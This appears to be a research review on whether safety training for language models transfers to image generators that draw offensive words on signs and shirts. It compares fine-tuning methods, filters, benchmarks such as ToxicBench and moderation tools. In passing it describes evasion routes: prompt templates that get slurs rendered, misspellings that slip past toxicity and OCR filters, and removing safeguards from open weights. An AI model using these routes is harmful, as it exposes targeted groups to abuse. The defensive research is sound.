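# Whether safety fine-tuning for text transfers to image generation

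## Safety training for language models and what it would mean for it to transfer

Text-to-image generators draw a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most of them are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. Early diffusion models could not render words correctly, but newer ones, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, can put legible text on a shop sign, a T-shirt or a newspaper page. By October 2026, according to *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026), image generators could do this natively, but safety benchmarks still rarely covered the risks.

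The harmless template "Little panda holding a sign that says" can produce an offensive image if the next word is a racial slur. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues completed this template and 217 others with 437 offensive words. All four diffusion models they examined readily drew such words.

Developers have spent years on safety fine-tuning for language models, which means further training a finished model so that it stops producing unwanted content. Training a language model never to write a slur does not determine whether an image generator will paint one on the panda's sign, because the two are separate networks with separate weights, and one outputs words while the other outputs pixels. The task is also a little different. Much of the research on text concerns chatbots that produce abuse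 of their own in reply to abuse, whereas in the panda template the user has already supplied the word and the generator only has to copy it.

### How language models learn not to write something

The simplest defence is to leave the model unchanged and add a filter, either a list of forbidden words or a classifier that scores text for toxicity. A filter can check the request, check the answer, or remove forbidden words from the model's candidates as it writes. *ToViLaG* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023) tested the last of these on image-captioning models. In one of them, BLIP-L, the share of input pictures that led to a toxic caption fell only from 34.6% to 26.7%, presumably because a caption can be offensive without containing any listed word. The paper's own method, which trained a small extra layer inside the model, reduced the share to 5.2%.

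Supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on requests paired with the answers developers want, so that those answers become more probable. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) lists the drawbacks: someone has to gather the data, the extra training takes computing time, and the model may get worse at other things.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of a language model's outputs rather than example answers for it to imitate. People rank several outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with a higher predicted reward. A ranking only shows that one answer is better than another, and both may be bad.

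Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Each training item holds a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Write r(y) for log p(y) − log p_ref(y), the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer compared with a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is then

−log σ( β [ r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ] ),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains ground on the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several variants made for safety, among them one that deliberately generates harmful answers in order to train against them.

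The CRINGE loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The CRINGE Loss*, works word by word (strictly, token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one). Good examples go through ordinary training. For each token in a bad example, the method draws an alternative from the tokens that the model itself currently ranks highest, and compares the two scores. If s⁻ is the score of the bad token and s⁺ that of the alternative, the penalty is

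log( 1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺) ),

which is large when the model prefers the bad token and close to zero when it clearly prefers the alternative. After a round of training the model writes new answers, a classifier labels them good or bad, and training repeats on the larger set.

Adolphs and colleagues tested this on a chatbot with 400 million parameters, using toxic Wikipedia comments as prompts. The untreated chatbot replied safely 59.4% of the time. An older method, which only lowers the probability of bad tokens, raised this to 86.7%. One round of CRINGE raised it to 94.5%, and the repeated version to 99.9%, with no loss of quality in ordinary conversation. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the classifier that graded the replies had also labelled the training data, but a check with an independent toxicity classifier also showed an improvement.

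Two lighter methods modify the activations of a trained network. AURA (Suau et al.) dampens individual neurons in proportion to how well each one's activity separates toxic sentences from harmless ones. Activation steering adds a vector, called the steering direction, to the model's activations while it runs. This vector is usually the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe prompts.

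### Embedded text and depicted content

The papers on image safety use one label, NSFW ("not safe for work"), for sexual, abusive and similar content. In a picture, this label covers two things that need separate treatment. Depicted content is the scene the picture shows, such as nudity or violence. Embedded text is the words drawn in the picture, such as on a sign, in a caption or across a T-shirt. A picture of a harmless scene, such as a panda, can still contain abusive text.

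Image safety is usually measured with detectors that classify the depicted scene. A common pair is NudeNet, for nudity, and Q16, for violence, gore and other disturbing imagery. *Memes Without Hate Speech* (Koltermann, 2026), an article from the German research centre where Kumar works, quotes Kumar as saying that such detectors "do not understand the semantic meaning of text embedded within images". A safety method could therefore get a perfect score on the standard tests without changing the panda's sign.

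The distinction is not always clear. Some phrases are harmless on a hospital poster and insulting next to a picture of people from a particular group, even though neither the phrase nor the picture would offend anyone on its own. But most of the words in Kumar and colleagues' list are offensive wherever they appear, and the distinction holds for those.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues separately measured toxic output from models that caption images and models that generate them. They scored captions with PerspectiveAPI, an online toxicity classifier, and generated images with three classifiers of their own, which detected pornographic, violent and bloody content. The captioning model BLIP produced at least one toxic caption for 32.5% of the toxic images it received, and Stable Diffusion produced at least one toxic image for 23.3% of toxic prompts. The researchers did not check the generated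 images for words, but generators of the time would have drawn little legible text. They doubted that methods from language generation would apply directly to these models. They ran their main detoxification experiments only on captioning because image generators varied too much in design for them to choose where to intervene.

Image generators still depict harmful content. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), human raters judged 1,500 pictures from five open generators, some of them community versions that bypass content restrictions. They found harmful content in 89.2% of pictures from gore prompts, 47.6% from sexual prompts and 43.6% from prompts about stereotypes.

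### Three meanings of "transfer"

"Safety training transfers to image generation" could mean that the same training algorithm also works on an image generator. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to image generation in *AlignGuard*. They had a language model write pairs of prompts for nearly identical scenes, one with an unsafe element and one without, had the generator draw both, and trained it to prefer the safe picture. Only the algorithm transfers in this case, because the generator learns from new pictures and nothing that a chatbot learned about safety enters its weights.

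A training method can also depend on the medium it was designed for. CRINGE needs a score for every candidate token, but a diffusion model has no vocabulary of output tokens to score. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) describe the nearest attempt for text inside images in the first version of *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*. They tried a negative loss that would make part of the generator "forget" offensive words, but dropped it because the loss was about 10⁻⁹, too small for the numerical precision of the training.

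Transfer could also mean reusing weights. Every text-to-image generator contains a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a backbone, which makes the image from those vectors. Developers can put an encoder that has already had safety training directly into a generator. Safe-CLIP, a retrained version of the widely used CLIP encoder, is a straightforward example. A more tempting option is to use a modern language model as the encoder, since any safety training it has had would carry over without extra work.

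There is little sign that safety training transfers when an image generator uses a chat model as its text encoder. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) ran 4,703 prompts for inappropriate scenes through two such generators, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, and through two FLUX models that use the older encoders CLIP and T5. Before any intervention, the unsafe-output rate, or the share of prompts that yield a picture judged unsafe, was 38.4% for Qwen-Image and 30.4% for Z-Image-Turbo, compared with 30.7% and 28.6% for the FLUX models. This is not a controlled comparison, because the generators differ in much besides their encoders. The benefit might fail to appear because a chatbot refuses by writing text, while an encoder only passes vectors to the backbone that generates the image.

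Finally, transfer could mean taking a single direction from one model and using it in another. Poppi and colleagues compute a steering direction in a language model, translate it into the vector space of a generator's text encoder, and add it there. If this works, it is evidence that two models with different training represent "unsafe" similarly enough for a direction from one to work in the other, which rerunning DPO could not show. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that directions computed from text alone also made models that take images as input refuse more harmful requests that came with images. But those models still answer in text, so the directions only had to work on a new kind of input, whereas a direction added to a generator has to change the image it produces.

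### Which methods researchers have tried on images

Filters transfer to image generation most easily, because image prompts are also text. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audits how safety filters handle dialect. It covers a toxicity classifier built on the small language model DistilBERT, and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's vector with those of known harmful concepts. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) tests seven moderation tools on prompts for unsafe scenes. Kumar and colleagues used software to read the words in finished images, then applied a toxicity classifier to that text.

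Early reinforcement learning for diffusion models had little to do with safety. Two of the early methods covered in the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) rewarded pictures for matching their prompts and had no explicit safety aim. On the panda template, such a reward would, if anything, favour spelling the slur correctly. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) is designed to improve safety, but it is only loosely related to RLHF because its reward comes from directions in an embedding space rather than from a model of human preferences.

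Steering is most developed for scenes. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) adjusts activations inside two image generators using 2,300 pairs of prompts. Each pair describes a safe and an unsafe version of nearly the same scene.

| Method for text | Counterpart in image generation | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Word and toxicity filters | Classifiers that read the prompt, or the words in the finished picture | Embedded text (Kumar and colleagues); depicted content (*Seeing It Before It Happens*) |
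| Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers | Training on harmless replacement pictures; retraining the text encoder on safe and unsafe pairs (Safe-CLIP) | Embedded text (Kumar and colleagues, both methods); depicted content (Safe-CLIP) |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning with a reward for safe pictures | Depicted content (*SafeDiffusion-R1*) |
| DPO | DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures | Depicted content (Liu and colleagues) |
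| CRINGE | No direct counterpart; a "forgetting" loss proved too small to train with | Neither |
| Damping of neurons (AURA) | The same damping, applied inside the generator | Embedded text (Kumar and colleagues) |
| Steering of activations | A direction or learned shift, computed in the generator or carried over from a language model | Depicted content (Chrabąszcz and colleagues; Poppi and colleagues) |

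The evidence on embedded text is more limited than the table may suggest, because nearly all of it comes from one research group. Kumar and colleagues compared three existing methods on offensive embedded text: AURA, Safe-CLIP and ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion, which retrains layers of the backbone). Only AURA comes from work on language models. Safe-CLIP and ESD were designed to prevent unsafe scenes, and ESD is still used for that purpose, for instance as a baseline on 931 nudity prompts in *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026). Kumar and colleagues mention RLHF and CRINGE in their review of earlier work but did not use either as a baseline, and they did not test DPO.

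Kumar and colleagues state that they consider only methods that make the model itself safe, so that its developers can release the weights openly. This justifies leaving out filters, which a user can switch off, but not RLHF, DPO or CRINGE, which all change the weights. The paper concludes that existing methods from the language domain fail on embedded text, but its only evidence about existing methods that change the model comes from AURA. The remedy it proposes is itself a kind of supervised fine-tuning that keeps the offensive prompt and uses a harmless picture as the target.

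## How a word in a prompt becomes lettering in a picture

The methods in the table act on different parts of an image generator, so what each can do about a written word depends on how the generator processes that word. Suppose a user asks for a little panda holding a sign that says "welcome". Software called a tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. A common word such as "welcome" usually becomes a single number, which doesn't indicate the letters in the word. The text encoder then turns the numbers into vectors, one per token. Its layers mix information between tokens, so the vector for "welcome" also reflects that the word belongs on a sign.

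CLIP learned from captioned pictures. Its training rewarded it for giving a picture and its caption similar vectors, which depends more on the gist of the caption than on the exact spelling of its words. T5 learned from text alone, by filling in missing passages. The newest encoders are chatbot-style language models, and the generator uses their internal activations instead of a written answer. FLUX.2, for example, joins the activations of three layers of its language model into a vector of 15,360 numbers. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* reports that when each layer's share was blanked out in turn, losing the last one damaged the lettering most.

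The table below lists the encoders used by six generators from the safety experiments, including the older SDXL and DeepFloyd IF. Poppi and colleagues report the encoders for FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo.

| Generator | Text encoder | Backbone |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | U-Net (an older network design) |
| DeepFloyd IF | T5-XXL | U-Net |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL | Transformer |
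| FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5-XXL | Transformer |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images | Transformer |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3, a language model | Transformer |

Text encoders used together can do different jobs. In Stable Diffusion 3, CLIP and T5 both supply vectors for individual tokens. In FLUX.1, only T5 does, and CLIP supplies a single vector that summarises the whole prompt.

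### From vectors to pixels

The prompt's vectors influence the picture in the backbone's attention layers. Each layer computes a query from every patch of the unfinished picture, and a key and a value from every token of the prompt. With Q, K and V for the matrices of queries, keys and values, and d for the length of a query, the result is

softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) · V.

The softmax turns the match between a patch's query and each token's key into weights that add up to 1, and the patch receives the tokens' values in those proportions. A patch on the panda's sign can therefore take most of its information from "welcome", and a patch of fur from "panda".

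SDXL uses plain cross-attention, in which every layer receives the same prompt vectors from the encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 uses joint attention, in which the layers update the prompt vectors along with the picture. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* that each layer therefore receives a version of the prompt that earlier layers have altered.

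The backbone runs many times to make one picture. Each time, it estimates how much of the current picture is noise and removes some of it. Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 steps, or four in a faster version, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). The early steps set the layout and the later ones fill in the detail, so the sign takes shape before its letters are legible.

Most current generators do all this on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end. Small print can get lost in this process. The Qwen-Image-2.0 team compressed and restored text-heavy images with several decoders and measured how closely the results matched the originals, in decibels, where higher is better. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 29.9, FLUX.1 32.7 and the original Qwen-Image 36.6. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16, twice as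 much as those three, and still scored 32.8 after its decoder was trained on documents, slides and posters. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes a generator that avoids the problem by working directly on pixels.

Infinity, a generator from ByteDance, is autoregressive. Instead of removing noise, it predicts a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, much as a language model predicts text. Each piece is a grid that covers the whole picture, starting with a very coarse grid and adding finer detail with each new one. A relative of T5 encodes the prompt, and cross-attention passes the encoding to the backbone. Infinity assigns probabilities to its outputs, but each output is a bit in the code for a patch of the picture, and no single bit stands for a word or letter.

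### How spelling reaches the image

If the token for "welcome" carries no letters, the generator has to get the spelling from somewhere else. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) considered two possible sources: the encoder may have picked up spelling from its training text, or the backbone may have learned from captioned pictures what each token looks like when written. They thought the second was inefficient because the backbone would need to see each token written in a picture.

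"Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering" first tested the text encoders without any pictures. It kept each encoder fixed and trained the rest of its model to spell words from the encoder's vectors. With the largest T5, the model spelled only 66% of the most common English words correctly. With ByT5, a relative of T5 that reads text byte by byte and so receives every letter, the figure was 98%. Size also helped. PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, spelled more than 99% of the words correctly, even though it doesn't receive individual letters either.

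Liu and colleagues then trained several image generators on the same data, changing only the encoder, and had each draw 2,000 single-word signs. The ByT5 versions beat the T5 versions by more than 25 percentage points on the most common words and more than 30 on the rarest. The T5 versions also added "-ed" to irregular verbs, as in "fighted" for "fought", in 11% of the pictures that tested for this, so their spelling was partly based on meaning and grammar. The ByT5 versions never made this mistake, but they did drop, repeat and merge letters, which the researchers attribute to the backbone. ByT5 differs from T5 in other ways, mainly in being trained on many languages, but that would more likely hurt its English spelling than help it.

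On general prompts, human raters thought the T5 version matched the prompt better 60% of the time when compared with the version that used letters alone. A hybrid that used the large T5 and a small ByT5 side by side kept the better spelling and closed most of this gap.

Later generators use this idea in different ways. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes a design similar to the hybrid, in which a language model encodes the prompt and ByT5 also encodes the words to be drawn. LongCat-Image has one encoder, but splits anything in quotation marks into single characters before encoding it, which the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) says helps the model learn faster from less data. Qwen-Image-2.0 relies more on its training material, which includes slides, comics and posters with captions that transcribe their text. Its encoder is far smaller than PaLM, so the backbone has probably learned much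 of the spelling from these pictures, which Liu and colleagues thought inefficient.

### The layers that choose the word

Staniszewski and colleagues looked for the part of the backbone that determines which word appears. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the word to be drawn, such as the inscription on a sign. They ran the generator on the second prompt and stored the keys and values that each attention layer computed from it. Then they generated a picture from the first prompt, replacing one layer's keys and values with the stored ones. If the second word appeared in the picture, that layer controlled the wording. They repeated this for every layer and used OCR, software that reads the words in an image, to check which word appeared.

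Only one of 24 layers responded in Stable Diffusion 3, one of 22 in DeepFloyd IF, and three of 70 in SDXL. These layers hold 0.23%, 0.21% and 0.61% of the models' parameters, respectively. The shares are so small partly because they count only the matrices that compute keys and values from the prompt. The models still need the rest of the backbone to form the letters. The researchers found where the information about which word to form enters it.

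Swapping the prompt in these layers changes little besides the wording. When the second prompt described a different object as well as a different word, the picture showed the new word but kept the original object. In SDXL, swapping the prompt in the three layers altered the wording almost as well as swapping it in all 70, and kept far more of the background. In Stable Diffusion 3, the style of the lettering, such as neon or graffiti, changed only when the researchers swapped the prompt in at least seven layers, by which point the rest of the picture had changed too.

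Staniszewski and colleagues also used the layers to suppress offensive words. For 400 prompts, they fed a harmless replacement to the located layers and the original prompt to the rest, then ran a toxicity classifier on the text OCR could read. In Stable Diffusion 3, the average toxicity score was 0.018, compared with 0.57 for Safe Diffusion, a method that steers generation away from unsafe scenes. Replacing the word throughout the generator produced a similar score, 0.015, but changed the picture much more. The method needs other software to spot the offensive word and suggest a substitute, so it is closer to a precise filter than to safety fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues later fine-tuned the same layers instead. All three generators in the search predate the use of chatbot-style models as encoders, and control over the wording may be less concentrated in a few layers in newer designs.

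### Meaning that leaks from the sign into the scene

Even if one layer determines the lettering, the other layers also receive the quoted word. Staniszewski and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 3 draw a young man holding a sign with either an insult or a milder version of it. When the whole prompt used the milder wording, his face looked less angry and more neutral. When only the lettering layer received the milder wording, his face did not become more neutral, so the insult was still affecting his expression even though it no longer appeared on the sign.

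In October 2026, *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* showed that this is common. The researchers covered the lettering in finished pictures and had a vision model check whether the things the text described appeared in the scene. A picture of a bus station with a sign about a leather suitcase, for example, might also show a suitcase. This happened with all six generators they tested, including the commercial GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, which usually spelled the text correctly as well. In FLUX.2, the scene began to reflect the text before the letters were legible. Quoted text can therefore make a generator depict something unsafe even when the rest of the prompt is harmless.

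The proposed remedy uses this timing. For the first 20 steps, it masks the parts of the prompt's vectors that matter most for the quoted text, then restores them so that the letters can form. On FLUX.2, this reduced the share of test prompts with leakage from 97.5% to 65.0%. Lettering on those prompts was as accurate as before, but on harmless prompts with several pieces of text, the share of words drawn correctly fell from 93.7% to 86.7%.

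### How well the newest generators write

The best generators make few mistakes on short texts. *HiDream-O1-Image* reports English scores on LongText-Bench, where 1 is perfect, of 0.98 for Nano Banana 2, 0.96 for GPT-Image-2 and 0.94 for Qwen-Image. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) points out that, despite its name, the benchmark mostly uses texts of under 100 characters.

Longer passages are much harder. Hong and Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*, asked generators to reproduce passages of 64 to 512 words from Wikipedia as plain black text on white. GPT-Image-2 got 4.9% of characters and 28.3% of words wrong, and Qwen-Image got 42.6% and 64.2% wrong. Errors increased with length.

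The most recent test, *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026), is deliberately hard. It sets tasks such as a page with twelve rhyming lines that all end in "-ation", and counts a picture as a success only if it meets every condition. Nano Banana Pro succeeded on 41.5% of the text tasks, GPT-Image-2.5 on 30.4%, GPT-Image-2 on 20.8% and Seedream 5.0 Pro on 19.0%. FLUX.2 dev, whose weights are public, succeeded on 1.4%. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to write. GPT-Image-2.5's score doubled to 62.2% when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first.

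Qwen-Image-2.0 accepts prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens, enough for a full slide or poster. Most comparisons with its rivals rate the whole picture, not just the lettering. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional raters gave its Pro version 7.0 out of 10 overall, compared with 9.1 for GPT-Image-2, 8.6 for Nano Banana Pro and 6.4 for Seedream 5.0.

The best image generators can already draw a word or short phrase legibly. Most slurs and insults are that short, so the generators' weakness on long passages offers little protection.

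### Differences from a language model's output

Several features of this process might explain why a safety method that works on text fails on lettering. Experiments with particular methods can support or undermine these hypotheses.

A diffusion model has no next-word probabilities for safety training to lower, which is why CRINGE was already ruled out. It estimates noise over the whole picture, where a slur is only a pattern of strokes across some of the patches. Training can still compare whole pictures, as DPO does, but that comparison includes the panda's fur and the background as well as the sign. If this is a serious obstacle, methods that change only the lettering should do better than methods that train on the whole picture.

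A diffusion model also has no way to refuse, because it turns every prompt into a picture. The closest it can come is to draw a blank sign or a different word, and developers have to train it to do that. Ordinary training discourages this. For example, one of the reward models for Qwen-Image-2.0 penalises pictures that leave out something the user specified. Unified models, which both answer in text and generate images, can refuse in words.

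It may also matter that even generators with safeguards "tend to simply copy-paste the text from the prompt to the image", as Staniszewski and colleagues observed. A generator that has learned to copy words in general may be able to copy a slur that never appeared in its training pictures, so filtering those pictures may not help. And if copying works much the same way for every word, weakening the parts of the network that respond to toxicity could damage the lettering of "welcome" as badly as that of a slur. However, the "fighted" errors show that meaning can also affect spelling, and generators sometimes add text of their own. In *WeGenBench* (2026), fewer than half of the characters that Nano Banana 2 drew were part of the requested text.

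A word may also reach the backbone through more than one text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 uses three, so a safety method that retrains only one leaves the word's encodings from the other two unchanged. Seedream 2.0 has an extra ByT5 encoder, which would likewise still pass the word's letters to the backbone after a change to the main encoder. Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo have a single encoder, so changing it should have more effect.

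A slur that has lost a letter usually remains readable, yet Kumar and colleagues found that small spelling errors are enough to get an offensive word past toxicity software. A safety method that causes such errors can therefore improve a toxicity score even though people can still read the insult. A method can also appear to work because it garbles all lettering, which only a test on harmless words would reveal.

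## Filtering prompts and pictures, and scoring the words that appear

A text filter can run before or after an image generator, and neither kind depends on how the generator works. A filter that runs before can classify the prompt, then refuse the request or have a language model rewrite it. In a filter that runs after, OCR software reads any words in the picture and a toxicity classifier scores them. If the score is too high, other software can blur or paint over the word and leave the rest of the picture alone.

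Kumar and colleagues call both filters naive and reject them. They measured how often the OCR filter misses an offensive word, but they offer only arguments and examples against the prompt filter. A prompt filter catches every word in their benchmark.

### The words and prompts in ToxicBench

To build the benchmark, ToxicBench, Kumar and colleagues started with 2,954 English slurs from two public word lists. They scored each word with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and kept the 437 words that scored above 0.9. They split these at random into 337 words for training and 100 for testing, then put every word into each of 218 prompt templates, such as the panda with its sign or a photographer in a printed T-shirt. This gave 73,466 training prompts and 21,800 test prompts.

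GPT-4 supplied a harmless partner for each offensive word. The researchers asked for partners close to the original in meaning, grammar and spelling, and sent back any that Detoxify flagged. The harmless words in the test set include "truck", "shark" and "hill". Similar spelling keeps the words close in length, which makes the comparison fairer because a generator has more chances to make a mistake in a longer word.

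No test word appears in training, so the benchmark can test whether a method works on new words. The test is weaker than it sounds because all 218 templates appear in both halves, which means no method is tested on an unfamiliar kind of prompt. The random split also separates individual words rather than word families. Several of the test examples that Kumar and colleagues print share a root, and other forms of that root probably ended up in the training half.

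### Filtering the prompt

The words in ToxicBench were selected with Detoxify, so a prompt filter that uses Detoxify flags all 437 of them. Kumar and colleagues report this 100% rate as a baseline for the OCR filter. ToxicBench therefore cannot be used to find failures in this prompt filter.

Kumar and colleagues object to prompt filters partly because some words are offensive only in certain scenes. They found several such words that passed every toxicity classifier they tried. This is a real weakness, but they give only a few examples and don't estimate how common it is. ToxicBench can't provide an estimate either, because the 0.9 threshold removed 2,517 of the original 2,954 words, including any that Detoxify rated harmless on their own. The discarded words would test prompt filters better than the remaining ones.

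Kumar and colleagues also object that filters slow the system down and block harmless requests, though they measure neither. The delay is probably minor, since a small classifier can check a one-line prompt in far less time than it takes to run the dozens of steps that generate a picture. Wrongly blocked requests are a bigger concern. A school might want an anti-bullying poster that quotes an insult, and a classifier that scores only the words can't distinguish this from abuse.

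The word-replacement experiment by Staniszewski and colleagues showed that rewriting the prompt works well once software has found the offensive word. Finding the word is the difficult part, because a user can misspell it or describe it without typing it. Generators also add text that nobody asked for, which a prompt filter can't catch.

Latent Guard, introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to go beyond lists of forbidden words. It adds a small trained network to the generator's text encoder to compare each prompt with a list of harmful concepts, and blocks any prompt that comes close enough to one of them. Developers can add concepts to the list without retraining the network, and the filter can catch a paraphrase that contains no listed word. This was a clear advance for depicted content, because people can describe the same scene in many ways. It matters less for the panda's sign, because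 the exact word is in the prompt and an ordinary classifier can find it.

### Reading the finished picture

Kumar and colleagues ran the OCR filter and two detectors made for unsafe scenes on pictures that five generators made from prompts with offensive words. The table gives the share of pictures that each one flagged. The last column gives the average number of wrong letters in the offensive word before any safety treatment. That column and the Infinity figures come from the first version of the paper.

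| Generator | OCR and Detoxify | Stable Diffusion's safety filter | Multi-headed detector | Average letter errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 90.83% | 46.45% | 16.24% | 0.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 76.43% | 33.18% | 13.95% | 1.00 |
| Infinity | 64.78% | 31.23% | 9.67% | 1.76 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 60.64% | 34.32% | 6.40% | 1.89 |
| SDXL | 49.66% | 27.45% | 6.63% | 2.14 |

Detoxify recognises all of these words when they are typed correctly, so when the OCR filter misses one, either the generator must have misspelled it or the OCR software must have misread it. Kumar and colleagues show pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 in which the extracted text scores below 0.1, although anyone can see what the word is meant to be.

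The table also shows that the filter works better on generators that spell better. The five generators rank in the same order in the first column as in the last, although another table in the AAAI paper puts Stable Diffusion 3 at 1.84 letter errors, which would move it below Infinity. All five date from 2023 and 2024. The best current generators rarely misspell single words, so an OCR filter should miss a smaller share of their slurs than the 9% it missed with FLUX. The misses largely reflect how badly the older generators spelled, though Kumar and colleagues treat them as a reason to give up on OCR filters. The improvement has limits, because a better generator can also draw convincing graffiti or ornate script, which people can read more easily than OCR software can.

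The miss rates probably overstate the harm as well. The researchers count every unflagged picture as harmful content that got through, but some of these pictures, especially those from SDXL, must contain lettering too garbled for anyone to recognise an insult. In their user study, people recognised the offensive words in only about 79% of pictures made before any treatment.

Kumar and colleagues do not test an obvious repair. Instead of passing the misread word to a toxicity classifier, the filter could check whether it is within a letter or two of any word on a list of offensive words. That would catch most near misses, but it would also flag some harmless words that look like slurs, particularly short ones. Whether the repair is worthwhile would depend on how often this happened. The published results include no false-alarm rate for the existing OCR filter either, because they cover only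 pictures that were supposed to contain an offensive word.

### Why scene detectors catch some of the words

The two scene detectors do much worse than OCR. The multi-headed detector flags 6% to 16% of the pictures, and the filter supplied with Stable Diffusion flags 27% to 46%.

In Koltermann's article, Kumar says that such detectors do not understand embedded text. This explains the first detector's results better than those of the second, Stable Diffusion's filter, which flagged nearly half of FLUX's pictures. It should not have flagged so many if it could not recognize words. Kumar and colleagues attribute its success to CLIP, which the filter relies on. Captions for pictures of signs often repeat the words on the signs, so CLIP probably learned to recognize some written words in training.

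Another possible explanation is that the insult changed the rest of the scene, as with the angrier face that Staniszewski and colleagues observed, and the filter responded to that change rather than to the written word. Running the filter on the images with the harmless partner words would help to settle this by showing how often it flags a panda with a sign, whatever word is on the sign. Without that figure, the 27% to 46% is hard to interpret.

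Kumar and colleagues describe a third kind of detector, language models that accept images, as effective for unsafe pictures, but they did not test one on embedded text. This is a significant gap, because such a model can read misspelled words and take the surrounding scene into account, both of which OCR with Detoxify does badly.

### Filters that users can remove

The strongest argument against filters is that users can switch them off once a company has published the model's weights. Kumar and colleagues call this their most important objection to prompt filters, and it applies equally to OCR filters, even perfectly accurate ones.

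Changing the weights, as Kumar and colleagues go on to do, is not permanent either. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* points out that people can fine-tune an open generator to undo its safety measures, and that websites already distribute such versions. Retraining a generator takes more skill and computing time than switching off a filter, and most users will never try it. Safety fine-tuning therefore protects against accidents and casual misuse but only delays a determined user.

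The argument doesn't apply to generators that stay on a company's servers. The company can compare filtering and fine-tuning by how well each works and how much it costs, and it can use both.

### How well moderation tools judge pictures

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (October 2026) tested three moderation tools that developers can add to their own products: OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. The tests used the 1,500 pictures that people had already judged. Recall is the share of harmful pictures that a tool flagged, and precision is the share of flagged pictures that were harmful.

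| Type of content | OpenAI: recall / precision | Rekognition: recall / precision | ShieldGemma: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% |
| Sexual content | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% |

Hate speech is the category closest to abusive lettering, and two of the three tools missed nearly all of it. Part of the reason is that neither OpenAI's tool nor ShieldGemma has a category for hateful pictures, so the researchers used the highest score that each gave in any category.

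The researchers also calculated the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen harmful picture higher than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is chance. For self-harm, OpenAI's tool reached 0.95. It ranked the pictures very well and missed most of the harmful ones only because the threshold was too high. For hate speech it reached 0.49, so its scores contained no useful information and a different threshold would not have helped.

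The hate-speech pictures mix symbols, scenes and words, and the study does not report separate results for pictures with lettering. Slurs drawn as text were one of several examples in the instructions for writing the prompts. The differences between generators are indirect evidence that lettering mattered. People found hateful content in 70% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew from these prompts and 62% of those from FLUX.1, the two generators that write legibly, compared with 28% to 36% for three generators based on older designs. But each generator drew only 50 pictures, and better generators follow all parts of a prompt more closely, so legible text may account for only some of the difference.

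In the pictures that escaped all three tools, the researchers noticed misspelled words, distorted letters and text at awkward angles, which they thought might have hidden part of the meaning. They also found pictures in which the offence depended on the combination of text, symbols and setting. Kumar and colleagues describe the same two problems, but neither study counted how often they occurred. All eight human judges had a Greek cultural background, and they agreed with one another much less often about hate speech than about gore, so their judgements of hate speech are less certain.

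### What OpenAI and Google check

OpenAI uses more elaborate checks in its own image products. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a filter on the prompt, followed by a "safety reasoning model" that examines both the generator's inputs and the finished picture. This model accepts images and is trained on OpenAI's content rules, so it is the kind of detector that Kumar and colleagues did not test.

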